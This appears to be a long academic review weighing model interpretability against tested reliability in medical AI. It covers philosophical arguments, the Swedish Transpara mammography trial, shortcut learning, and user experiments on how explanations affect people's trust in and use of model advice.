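The amount of testing a model needs depends on how much harm an error would do. A model that makes no dangerous mistakes in 300 test cases could still have a true rate of 1 per cent, because a model with that rate would make none in 300 cases about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

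Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot replace this evidence. A program that draws heat maps is itself too complicated for a doctor to follow, so a doctor who trusts a model because of its heat map is relying on a second opaque program. This is a fair criticism of untested explanations. But by their own theory a method can be reliable without being transparent, so researchers could establish an explanation method's reliability by checking its output against the model. The argument does not apply to readable models, which need no separate program to explain them. Durán and Jongsma also call transparency necessary but not sufficient for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that trust does not require transparency.

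Maya Krishnan argues that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, which leads to similar practical advice. A regulator who worries about discrimination can compare a model's errors for men and women without interpreting the model. Krishnan also distinguishes the causes of an output from reasons that would justify it. Krishnan's example, quoted in Pedeferri's *Against Interpretability* (2021), is a person who is asked why they gave an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

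In 2021 the medical AI researchers Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam applied the criticism to explanations of single cases. They accept that explanations can help developers and auditors study a model's general behaviour, but deny that current methods can reassure a doctor about an individual patient. A doctor with a heat map still has to guess what the model responded to in the highlighted area. They recommend thorough validation instead. *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis* adds that heat maps from networks with random weights can look much like those from trained networks, so a doctor can find a map convincing even though the network behind it has learned nothing.

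### Learning about the world from an opaque model

Scientists often want a model to help them understand why people fall ill or why cities become segregated, as well as to give them advice they can act on. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that they can gain this understanding through a model without understanding the model itself in detail. Sullivan thinks the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon being studied.

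Sullivan's first example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin on a board stand for two groups of residents. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, although no coin moves just for being in a minority. Researchers learn the same thing about cities whether they run the model with real coins or in any programming language. By itself, the model shows only that mild preferences could cause segregation. It could help explain segregation in real cities only after researchers found evidence, about 20 years later, that such preferences affect where people live.

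Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque.

| What the network does | Evidence linking it to the phenomenon | What people can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies melanoma in photographs of skin | Extensive, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer | Why some moles need a biopsy |
| Predicts 78 medical problems from patients' records (a system called Deep Patient) | Partial, because some predictions seem to depend on doctors' decisions to order tests | Which correlations deserve further research |
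| Predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs | Weak, because it picks up grooming and the way people pose | Almost nothing about the origins of sexual orientation |

The third network's makers presented it as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both faces and sexual orientation. Given five photographs of each person, the network had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. These scores do not support the theory, because a network could achieve them by using hairstyles. Sullivan concludes that opacity cannot explain why one network is more informative than another, since all three are equally opaque.

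Sullivan does require some knowledge of the model. People can learn little from it if they know only its inputs and outputs, and they also need to rule out that it relies on a stand-in, such as the snow in photographs of wolves. This is a substantial concession, because finding out whether a network relies on snow means studying it, or at least testing it on photographs chosen for the purpose.

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart replies that strong evidence for the link is not enough to explain why something happened. To understand why there was a thunderstorm, a person must have an explanation that is at least roughly correct, be justified in accepting it, and be able to reason with it, for instance about what would have happened in drier air. A scientist who predicts the storm with a neural network can say only that the network turns these measurements into that forecast,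 and that its forecasts are usually right. The scientist does not know whether the network has learned a law or a mechanism.

Beisbart compares this with a conventional weather simulation. The simulation may involve just as many calculations, but its makers built it on the equations of fluid motion, so they know it contains laws that help explain the weather. Scientists lack a description of what the neural network does in terms of air and heat rather than artificial neurons. Beisbart discusses a network that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from the orbits of planets, and points out that the researchers had built two of Newton's other laws into it.

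Beisbart also grants that scientists can learn about causes by running an opaque model many times. One group trained a random forest on climate data and ran it with and without human influence. The model reproduced the observed warming only when they included that influence. This suggests that human influence is a cause of the warming, provided that the model tracks the relationship correctly and that no other cause changes at the same time. Researchers can use this method without knowing in detail how the model works internally, which supports Sullivan, but they learn one cause rather than a full explanation.

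Sullivan is right that examining a model's inner workings is not always the best way to learn about the world. Beisbart is also right that an accurate prediction does not explain why the predicted outcome occurs, but this does little to weaken the case for tested reliability. A dermatologist can have good reason to remove a mole based on a network's prediction without learning from the network why the mole became cancerous.

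### A trial with 106,000 women

Breast screening is a good example of the evidence this view requires. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women that compared this with AI-supported reading.

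The program, Transpara, gives each mammogram a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital mammography* explains that the program's makers calibrated it so that roughly a tenth of mammograms receive each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, instead of two reading every mammogram. The trial's early results showed 44 per cent fewer readings. Lund University, whose researchers led the trial, says that the program also marked suspicious findings on the images. The radiologists therefore saw the score and where the suspicious findings were, but not why the program had marked them.

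| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, first 80,033 participants | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Women called back for more tests, first 80,033 participants | 2.2% | 2.0% |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the interim analysis that produced the figures for the first 80,033 women. The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031). Interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, were 12 per cent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

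Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. ecancer reports that another early analysis put this increase at 29 per cent. Without AI, screening found 73.8 per cent of the cancers, and the other 26.2 per cent appeared later. Finding 29 per cent more at screening, with the same number appearing later, would raise sensitivity to about 78.4 per cent. The 12 per cent drop in later cancers accounts for the rest of the gain. Some of the extra cancers found at screening may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm, yet each of them raises sensitivity. In Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, the senior author Kristina Lång calls the interval cancer rate a very good surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. By that standard, the trial gives good evidence that the new arrangement is safe and weaker evidence that it saves lives.

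Unlike a measurement of the program's accuracy alone, the trial tested the whole arrangement, including how radiologists responded to the scores and marks. It shows that a screening service can find more cancers with half as much reading and without explaining the program to its staff. No group of radiologists in the trial received explanations, so it cannot show whether explanations would have helped or done harm.

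### Conditions nobody has tested

A test shows how reliable a program is only under the conditions of that test. The Swedish result concerns one version of Transpara, used by Swedish radiologists on women aged 40 to 74. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a study by researchers in Germany, used a slightly later version without recalibrating it, and cited the manufacturer's statement that the algorithm was the same as evidence that the two versions were equivalent. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability depends on place, and mention that Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

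Defenders reply that the remedy is more testing. The brain tumour review calls for tests on patients from other institutions and images from other scanners, and for checks that predicted risks match actual outcomes. Before anyone relies on a model, a hospital can also run it on its own patients while hiding the output from staff. London wants developers to look for the limits beyond which a model's accuracy breaks down.

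This is good advice, but nobody can test every condition, and London's own comparison with structural engineering shows why understanding also matters. Engineers can vouch for a bridge before it is built because they understand the forces that will act on it. A hospital that lacks such knowledge of its model needs a new test whenever something important changes, and it may not know which changes are important. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, accordingly treats opacity as a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model will work elsewhere, or harder for doctors to make good decisions with it.

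### Shortcuts that pass the test

A model that relies on a shortcut can do very well in a test if the shortcut also works for the test patients. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists surgical staples, pen marks and scanner artefacts among the things that can inflate accuracy this way. During the covid-19 pandemic, several research groups trained models on chest X-rays. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes how some of these models predicted bad outcomes partly from a marker outside the lungs, which showed that staff had used a portable X-ray machine. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray department.

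A tester can expose this shortcut by covering the marker, or by using X-rays from a hospital that takes all its images with portable machines. This answers the objection, since a model that relies on a shortcut passes only if the test is poor. But somebody first has to suspect the marker, and in this case heat maps pointed to it. So explanations can still be useful on this view because they suggest what to test, even if nobody should accept them as proof that a model is sound.

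A defender might also point out, correctly, that the marker is a real sign of severe illness, so a model that uses it will predict well as long as hospitals keep their habits. But the doctor already knows which of her patients were too ill to leave their beds, so she would learn nothing new from the model, despite its impressive accuracy. A trial that measures whether doctors do better with the model, as the Swedish one did, would reveal this, but comparing the model's predictions with patients' records would not.

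### One patient instead of an average

A doctor is responsible for individual patients, and good average results can hide bad ones for a small group. Suppose a model is right about 95 per cent of 10,000 patients, and 100 of them have a rare condition. The model could be wrong about all 100 and still reach 95 per cent overall if it were right about roughly 96 per cent of the others. The overall figure would badly mislead a doctor treating one of those 100 patients.

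The usual reply is that doctors rely on averages for every drug they prescribe, and that testers can report results for narrower groups. Narrower results help when the group is large enough to test and somebody has thought of testing it, but not when the doctor has information that the model lacks. If a woman has a scar from a recent biopsy, her radiologist needs to know whether the program mistook the scar for a tumour. She cannot learn this from the program's sensitivity in 106,000 women. Ghassemi and colleagues would say that she cannot reliably learn it from a heat map either, and they may be right, but then she has to rely on her own reading of the image.

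Durán and Jongsma accept part of the objection, since they hold that reliability justifies believing an algorithm's output but does not by itself justify acting on it. They imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately because an infection could kill the baby. Another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both put safety first and may believe the algorithm, so they have to settle their disagreement by weighing the two harms.

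Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI systems become more accurate than doctors, doctors will have a professional obligation to follow them, even though nobody can meaningfully explain how the systems reach their conclusions. They worry that patients may then have to decide without knowing what the advice is based on. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors need to explain what the possible treatments would mean for the patient, but not the algorithm. Leaving aside any legal duty to give reasons, this is enough for a patient choosing between surgery and drugs, but less satisfactory for one who suspects that the diagnosis is wrong.

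### What monitoring can and cannot catch

Because no test before release can cover everything, defenders of this view also want hospitals to keep checking a model in use. For example, Transpara should give its highest score to about a tenth of mammograms, so a busy clinic could notice within days if a new scanner doubled that share. A rise in false alarms would take longer to confirm, because the women have to come back for further tests.

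Missed cancers are much harder to monitor. At the trial's rates, screening with AI misses about 1.5 cancers per 1,000 women, and some of these take two years to appear. A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year would expect to miss about 15. If the true number rose by a third, to 20, the clinic could not tell the increase from chance, because the yearly count normally varies by about 4 in either direction. If ten such clinics pooled their records, they would expect 150 missed cancers and see 200, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

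More records do not help when nobody observes the outcome. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. A doctor who gives antibiotics to every baby the algorithm flags cannot tell which of them would have stayed healthy without treatment. Monitoring also cannot detect a shortcut while the shortcut still works. If a hospital started using portable machines for all its patients, the covid models would begin to make mistakes, and patients could be harmed before staff saw the problem in the records. Even then, the hospital could not tell from the rising number of errors whether the cause was the machines, the patients or the model.

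## Whether explanations correct experts' false beliefs about a model

A doctor might believe that asthma raises the pneumonia model's predicted risk, when it actually lowers it. Each of the four views suggests a different remedy. Rudin would show her the model's own asthma curve, and Páez would show her a simpler model that approximates the original. Miller would ask what she had expected and explain why the model predicted a low risk for her asthmatic patient rather than a high one. People who put tested reliability first would check the model's advice on asthmatic patients and worry less about what she believes. Experiments can show whether explanations change beliefs like hers, but most participants so far have been lay people.

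### How researchers detect a false belief

The most direct test is to hide the model's output and ask people to predict it. The doctor might do well on this test and still be wrong about how asthma affects the output, because most pneumonia patients don't have it. A what-if question, such as how the output would change if the same patient had no asthma, would reveal her mistake. Asking her to name the most important inputs is less informative, since she could correctly name asthma and still think it raises the predicted risk.

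Researchers often don't know what a real model relies on, so some of them plant a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, after pasting a hospital's tag onto the images of all the children who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to other X-rays and estimated

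P( output with the tag is "pre-puberty" | output without the tag is something else ).

The researchers classed a network as faulty if this probability was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every mark they tested. In a separate experiment on dog breeds, participants looked at explanations and said whether they would recommend the model. Participants could give a low rating without having found the shortcut, so the researchers also asked for their reasons.

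### What an explanation cannot supply

Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about what people can learn from an explanation E that a program computes from the model g and a case x. First, if people can't see the model's output, E can improve their beliefs about what the output will be (gᴴ), because E depends on g. Second, once people see the output, E can't further improve their beliefs about the right answer (fᴴ) or the model's errors (zᴴ) unless they know something about the task.

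The reason is that

P( f(x) | x, g, E ) = P( f(x) | x, g ).

Someone who knew the case and the whole model could work out E for herself, so she would learn nothing new about the right answer from seeing it. She would learn nothing new about errors either, because an error is a difference between f(x) and g(x). Real users do not know the whole model, so Chen and colleagues also assume that g(x) is the best answer anyone could get from the model. Under that assumption, a person who knows nothing about the task can do no better than accept the output.

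Their example is an alien who sorts news stories without understanding human language. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with the sports section. But the alien doesn't know that basketball is a sport, so it can't tell whether the model is right.

The doctor is in a better position because she knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. When the explanation shows that the model lowers the predicted risk for patients with asthma, she can suspect an error. People can also learn something new about the task from an explanation. Chen and colleagues describe a model that treats the word "Chicago" as a sign that a hotel review is fake. People who invent a stay may name the city because they can't describe the street.

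The theorem does not require the person's knowledge to be true, so a doctor with a mistaken idea about a disease may use an explanation to "find" errors in correct outputs. The theorem also seems to leave out some useful general knowledge about models. If £50 more income would have turned a refusal into an approval, the case is borderline. Someone who knows nothing about lending, but knows that models often err on borderline cases, has a reason to check it, although they would have no better answer to offer.

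Chen and colleagues suggest adding information about errors to explanations, for example that the model is right about 90 per cent of the reviews in which "Chicago" mattered. The theorem does not apply to these explanations, because producing them requires comparing the model's predictions with the truth. People who put tested reliability first could welcome the proposal, since it amounts to reporting test results for a narrow group of cases.

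### With and without knowledge of the task

Chen and colleagues then ran an experiment with 242 American adults who were not selected for expertise. Participants judged whether invented people earned more than $50,000 a year. They were given each person's age and education, a model's output, and a highlight on the input that supposedly mattered more. For 106 participants, the researchers replaced the inputs' names with "feature A" and "feature B". This group agreed with the model 70.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.3 per cent for those who saw the names.

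The researchers arranged the outputs so that half conflicted with two common beliefs: that income rises with age and education, and that education matters more than age. Someone who held these beliefs and ignored the model would therefore have agreed with it half the time. Of the 136 people who saw the names, 70 held both beliefs, and the highlight's effect can be judged from their answers.

| Model's output | Highlighted input | Agreement |
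|---|---|---|
| As they would expect | Education | 90.7% |
| As they would expect | Age | 83.6% |
| The opposite | Education | 22.1% |
| The opposite | Age | 25.0% |

In the first two rows the output is the same and only the explanation differs, so the explanation accounts for the 7-point gap (p = 0.017). Whether people expected the output had a much larger effect. The experiment supports the claim that people judge explanations by what they already believe. It can't show whether explanations made anyone's beliefs more accurate, because the people were invented and there were no right answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not directly validate their theorems.

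### The flat with three bathrooms

Readable models should be the best case for correcting false beliefs, since the explanation is the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 lay people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight facts about each flat. Everyone in an experiment saw the same flats and practically the same outputs, but only some saw the model's formula.

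In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula predicted the model's output best. People who saw the eight-fact formula did worst, behind even those who saw no formula. This fits Rudin's opinion that a readable model has to be very small.

The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra ones raised its estimate by $700,000. Participants who had seen the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than the others did (p = 0.003), and made larger errors on a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Like Expert A in the invented example of the two radiologists, people who saw the two-fact formula were better at predicting the model's estimates but no better at recognising its mistakes.

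| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did the formula make it harder to correct the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Nothing | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match the rest of the country | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated each price before they saw the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning that the flat was unusual | Only without the warning |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the first two experiments, people could also see their own prediction of the model's output when they estimated the price, which may have drawn their estimates towards it. Both explanations are plausible, and the warning is an easy remedy. An estate agent might have noticed the three bathrooms without a warning, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about experts, though they can be distracted too, particularly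 when they are busy.

The researchers themselves had used the formula to design this test. They saw how much the model added for a bathroom and looked for flats where that amount would be unreasonable. Specialists who were looking for a weakness could therefore find one by reading the model. This supports Rudin's view for people who build or audit models, but less strongly for a doctor who has ten minutes per patient.

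### Overestimated understanding

People often think they know how a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for it in people who use SHAP. They recruited 40 people from a university mailing list, who took part under a researcher's supervision, and 107 online workers. Most participants said they had no practical knowledge of AI. The participants studied loan applications, along with a model's predicted risk of default and the SHAP score of each input, and rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points.

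| When they rated their understanding | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing outputs only | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After studying the SHAP scores | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test on predicting its outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. The supervised group got 2.85 right on average and the online group 2.66, while guessing would have got 1.86 right on average. Taking the test did not lower people's opinion of their own understanding, but seeing the results did. The online group ended with a lower opinion of their understanding than before they saw any explanation. In the supervised group, writing an account of the model was enough to cause a clear drop.

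This is strong evidence that satisfaction with an explanation is a poor measure of understanding. It is weaker evidence against SHAP, because all the participants had seen the scores before they took the test. They predicted the model badly, but they might have done even worse without SHAP.

A faithful explanation can also create false beliefs. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 British lay people explanations of readable models that estimated the risk of a chronic disease. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to settle only one of them. For example, a bar chart might show how important body mass index and insulin were to the model, but not whether either one raised or lowered the predicted risk. The statement that raising both would increase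 the predicted risk was therefore impossible to infer.

Participants understood the bar charts better than the counterfactual explanations or the models' own formulas and diagrams, but they also drew more unsupported conclusions from them. Those who did so were more confident than those who recognised that the chart could not answer the question. A doctor may be more tempted to make this mistake than a lay person, because she can use her medical knowledge to guess what the chart leaves out. If a chart showed her only that asthma was important to the pneumonia model, she would probably assume that asthma raised the risk.

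### Explanations of wrong answers and wrong explanations of right ones

Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested whether explanations help people notice a simple defect in AI systems that answer questions about pictures. The researchers secretly gave the systems some of the pictures in grey. The 160 participants, all lay people with normal colour vision, saw every picture in colour. Half saw only the systems' answers, and the other half also saw written explanations. The researchers used only questions that a system answered correctly when the picture was in colour and wrongly when it was in grey, so that they could attribute the errors to the missing colour.

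Participants rated the systems' abilities from 1 to 5. For the grey pictures, the average ratings for recognising colours were 1.69–1.84 without explanations, depending on the system and the type of picture, and 1.93–2.36 with them. Ratings for recognising shapes also rose, from 2.08–2.31 to 2.53–2.95. The higher colour ratings were a mistake, though the higher shape ratings may have been fair, since a grey picture still shows shapes. One system given a grey picture explained its answer by mentioning a yellow cylinder, probably because the question had mentioned yellow objects.

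The effect was modest. Participants could see that the answers were wrong, and they rated the systems poorly with or without explanations. They would have had less protection if they hadn't known the right answer, as is usually the case when a doctor asks for advice.

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, studied correct advice paired with incorrect explanations. They asked 160 American lay people, in four groups of 40, to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six photographs unaided, then twelve with help that differed by group, then six more unaided. The advice came from GPT-4o and was always right, but one group received explanations that described features of the wrong style.

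| Help | Correct afterwards, unaided | Change from the first test (percentage points) | Score for explaining the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | −2.9 | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 65.4% | +13.8 | 62.4% |
| Advice with correct explanations | 72.5% | +13.7 | 60.0% |
| Advice with incorrect explanations | 63.3% | +11.2 | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone, but their tests do not support this. The 9-point gap between the two groups that received explanations is not statistically significant (p = 0.085). Most of it existed before anyone received help, since the group with correct explanations improved by only 2.5 points more than the group with incorrect ones.

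The evidence of harm to people's reasoning is slightly better. People who received incorrect explanations were worse at explaining the styles than those who received advice alone (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple tests), but not significantly worse than those who received correct explanations or no help. The researchers deliberately chose a task that most people know little about, and an architect would probably have rejected the incorrect explanations. The experiment also measured what people learned about buildings, not what they believed about GPT-4o.

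### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

Explanations are most valuable for safety if they can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. To test whether they can, Adebayo and colleagues showed explanations of a model that classified dog breeds to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told only some participants about possible shortcuts. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the dog-breed model. The table gives the median ratings.

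| Explanation | Not told: sound model | Not told: faulty model | Told: sound model | Told: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective for people who had not been told about the shortcuts, because none led them to reject the faulty model. Heat maps and concept scores do seem to have made people a little more cautious, since each lowered the median rating for the faulty model from 4 to 3 without lowering it for the sound one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital could not rely on such a weak warning. Only people who knew about the shortcuts and saw concept scores rejected the faulty model. A concept score measures how much the model depends on something the user has named,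 such as a tag, so the user has to think of the tag first.

The researchers also compared heat maps with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a scale on which 1 means identical. With the simplest method, maps from the faulty dog-breed model scored 0.71 and those from the sound model scored 0.76, so an auditor who saw the tag highlighted could not have concluded that the model relied on it. Removing the tag and rerunning the model would be a much better test. When the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a visible mark, all the methods performed poorly, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

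Heat maps did help to reveal the marker that the covid models had used, but that marker was visible and appeared in the X-rays that the researchers examined. A heat map can't highlight a shortcut that isn't in the image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post hoc explanations may still be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. Even if an explanation contains a sign of the shortcut, someone has to notice it and understand what it means.

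### From lay people to experts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied people whose job includes finding faults in models. Caruana, who had worked on the pneumonia models, was one of the researchers. The team observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197. Each of the 11 examined a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The model was either a readable additive one or an opaque one explained with SHAP scores. The data the researchers had prepared contained four faults.

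| Fault in the data | Data scientists who found it |
|---|---|
| For a tenth of the high earners, the average age, 38, replaced the real one | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two inputs both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |

Together, the participants found the fault in 11 of 44 attempts. The first fault made the model's predictions jump at age 38, much as the pneumonia data had produced an oddly shaped heart-rate curve. Ten of the 11 participants did recognise that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, but the researchers had asked them about this directly, and they could answer without an explanation of the model.

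Few of the data scientists could accurately describe what the charts showed, although they had received a tutorial. Many favoured deploying the model despite noticing something suspicious, even when the researchers showed them nonsensical explanations. More experienced data scientists did this less often. Kaur and colleagues had no group search for the faults without the tools, so their study can't show how much the tools helped. But it is good evidence that lay people are not the only ones who trust explanations too readily.

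Unlike both groups, doctors have the knowledge of the task that Chen and colleagues' theorem requires, so a lay person's failure to recognise an error is weak evidence about whether a doctor would miss a medical one. Medical knowledge is less useful against faults that have nothing to do with medicine, such as a blurred background or an average entered in place of missing ages. The results on distraction and overconfidence are more likely to apply to doctors, because those results do not depend on ignorance of the task.

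A doctor and a data scientist might notice different things. A data scientist may see that a network responds to a mark in the corner of an X-ray without knowing what the mark is. A radiologist may recognise it as the label of a portable machine and know that staff use the machine for the sickest patients, but never have thought to check whether the network responds to the mark.

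## Whether explanations help experts accept right advice and reject wrong advice

A doctor's beliefs about a model affect her patients mainly through how she uses its advice. She can over-rely on the model by following wrong advice, or under-rely on it by rejecting right advice. A good explanation should reduce both errors. An explanation that only makes the advice more convincing will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

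Suppose a model advises a radiologist on whether each of 100 scans shows a tumour, and its advice is right for 80 of them. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Explanation | Right advice she rejects (of 80) | Wrong advice she follows (of 20) | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 84 |
| Makes all advice more convincing | 2 | 14 | 84 |
| Helps her tell right advice from wrong | 2 | 4 | 94 |

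The convincing explanation leaves her accuracy at 84, so a trial that reported only accuracy would miss the six extra errors she now accepts. In general, if p is the share of advice that is right, r the share of right advice she follows and w the share of wrong advice she follows, her accuracy on a yes-or-no task is

p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w).

An explanation that merely persuades an expert to accept more advice, raising her chances of accepting right and wrong advice by the same number of percentage points, improves her average accuracy if the model is right more than half the time. This calculation counts every rejection of wrong advice as a correct answer. It therefore overstates her accuracy on tasks with many possible answers, because a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one.

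An expert can agree with a model without relying on it. A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as the model may have reached it on her own. To tell whether she relied on the model, researchers need to know what she thought before she saw its advice.

For advice that takes the form of a number, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, use a measure called weight of advice:

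(first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate).

If a sonographer first judges a fetus to be 20 weeks old, sees the model's estimate of 24 and settles on 23, her weight of advice is 3/4, because she moved three of the four weeks towards the model's estimate. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the model, and 1 that she adopted its estimate. Nicolson and colleagues call her reliance appropriate if she moves towards the model's estimate when it is closer to the truth than her first one, or does not move towards it when it is no closer. Her move was therefore appropriate if the fetus is really 26 weeks old, but she over-relied if it is 21 weeks old.

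This definition can label a good decision as over-reliance. Suppose the true age is 22 weeks, she first says 21 and the model says 24. If she moves to 22, she is exactly right but counts as over-relying, because her first estimate was closer than the model's. Nicolson and colleagues accept this because they want to judge whether relying on the model was justified, and they report the errors separately.

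### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies in which people chose from a fixed set of answers. Haag divided each difference in accuracy by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ, to put different tasks on one scale. The last column below converts these effects into the chance that a randomly chosen person with explained advice does better than a randomly chosen person in the comparison group, assuming scores follow a normal curve.

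| Explained advice compared with | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Chance of doing better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 64% |
| Unexplained advice | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 53% |
| Unexplained advice, studies at low risk of bias only | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 51% |

If doctors' accuracy on some task had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, advice with an explanation would raise their accuracy by about 5 points over working alone. Compared with the same advice without an explanation, the gain would be less than 1 point, or about one more correct diagnosis in 100. That could still be worthwhile for a common disease, if producing and reading the explanation took no extra time or money.

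Even the small benefit is doubtful. Haag rated each study for faults such as poor randomisation or the exclusion of participants after the experiment had begun. Studies at high risk of bias showed an effect of 0.28, more than five times the effect in studies at low risk. When Haag left out only the high-risk studies, the pooled effect was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences were not significant.

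An average near zero could conceal large gains in some studies and large losses in others, but there is only slight evidence that it does. When Haag removed five unusual results, most of the variation between studies disappeared and the effect stayed at about 0.1. Haag did not compare experts with lay people, so the average is weak evidence about whether doctors respond differently.

Trials with experts are usually too small to show on their own whether explanations help. A trial would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a typical result. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with a model's advice and 88.5 per cent with the advice and a heat map. The 0.8-point gain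 from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, but a trial of this size could easily miss a real gain of 1 point.

### Lay people and doctors looking at skin

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, one with 623 lay people and one with 153 primary care physicians. It is a preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The lay people decided whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each saw 12 photographs, and the model was right about 10 of them. Everyone saw the model's prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heat map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a few lines of prose by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that accepts images.

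| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the model was right (points) | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With prose | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Prose explanations made people follow the model more, whether or not it was right. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.035). They still produced the largest overall gain, because the model was right five times out of six. If those effects stayed the same, prose explanations would raise average accuracy with any model that is right more than about 58 per cent of the time. Whether that improvement is worthwhile depends on the kinds of errors people make,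 since missing a melanoma is much worse than sending someone with a harmless mole to a doctor.

The physicians had a harder task, typing up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph from a list of 445 skin diseases. The model was right about 79 per cent of the time. Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever type of explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical knowledge protected them.

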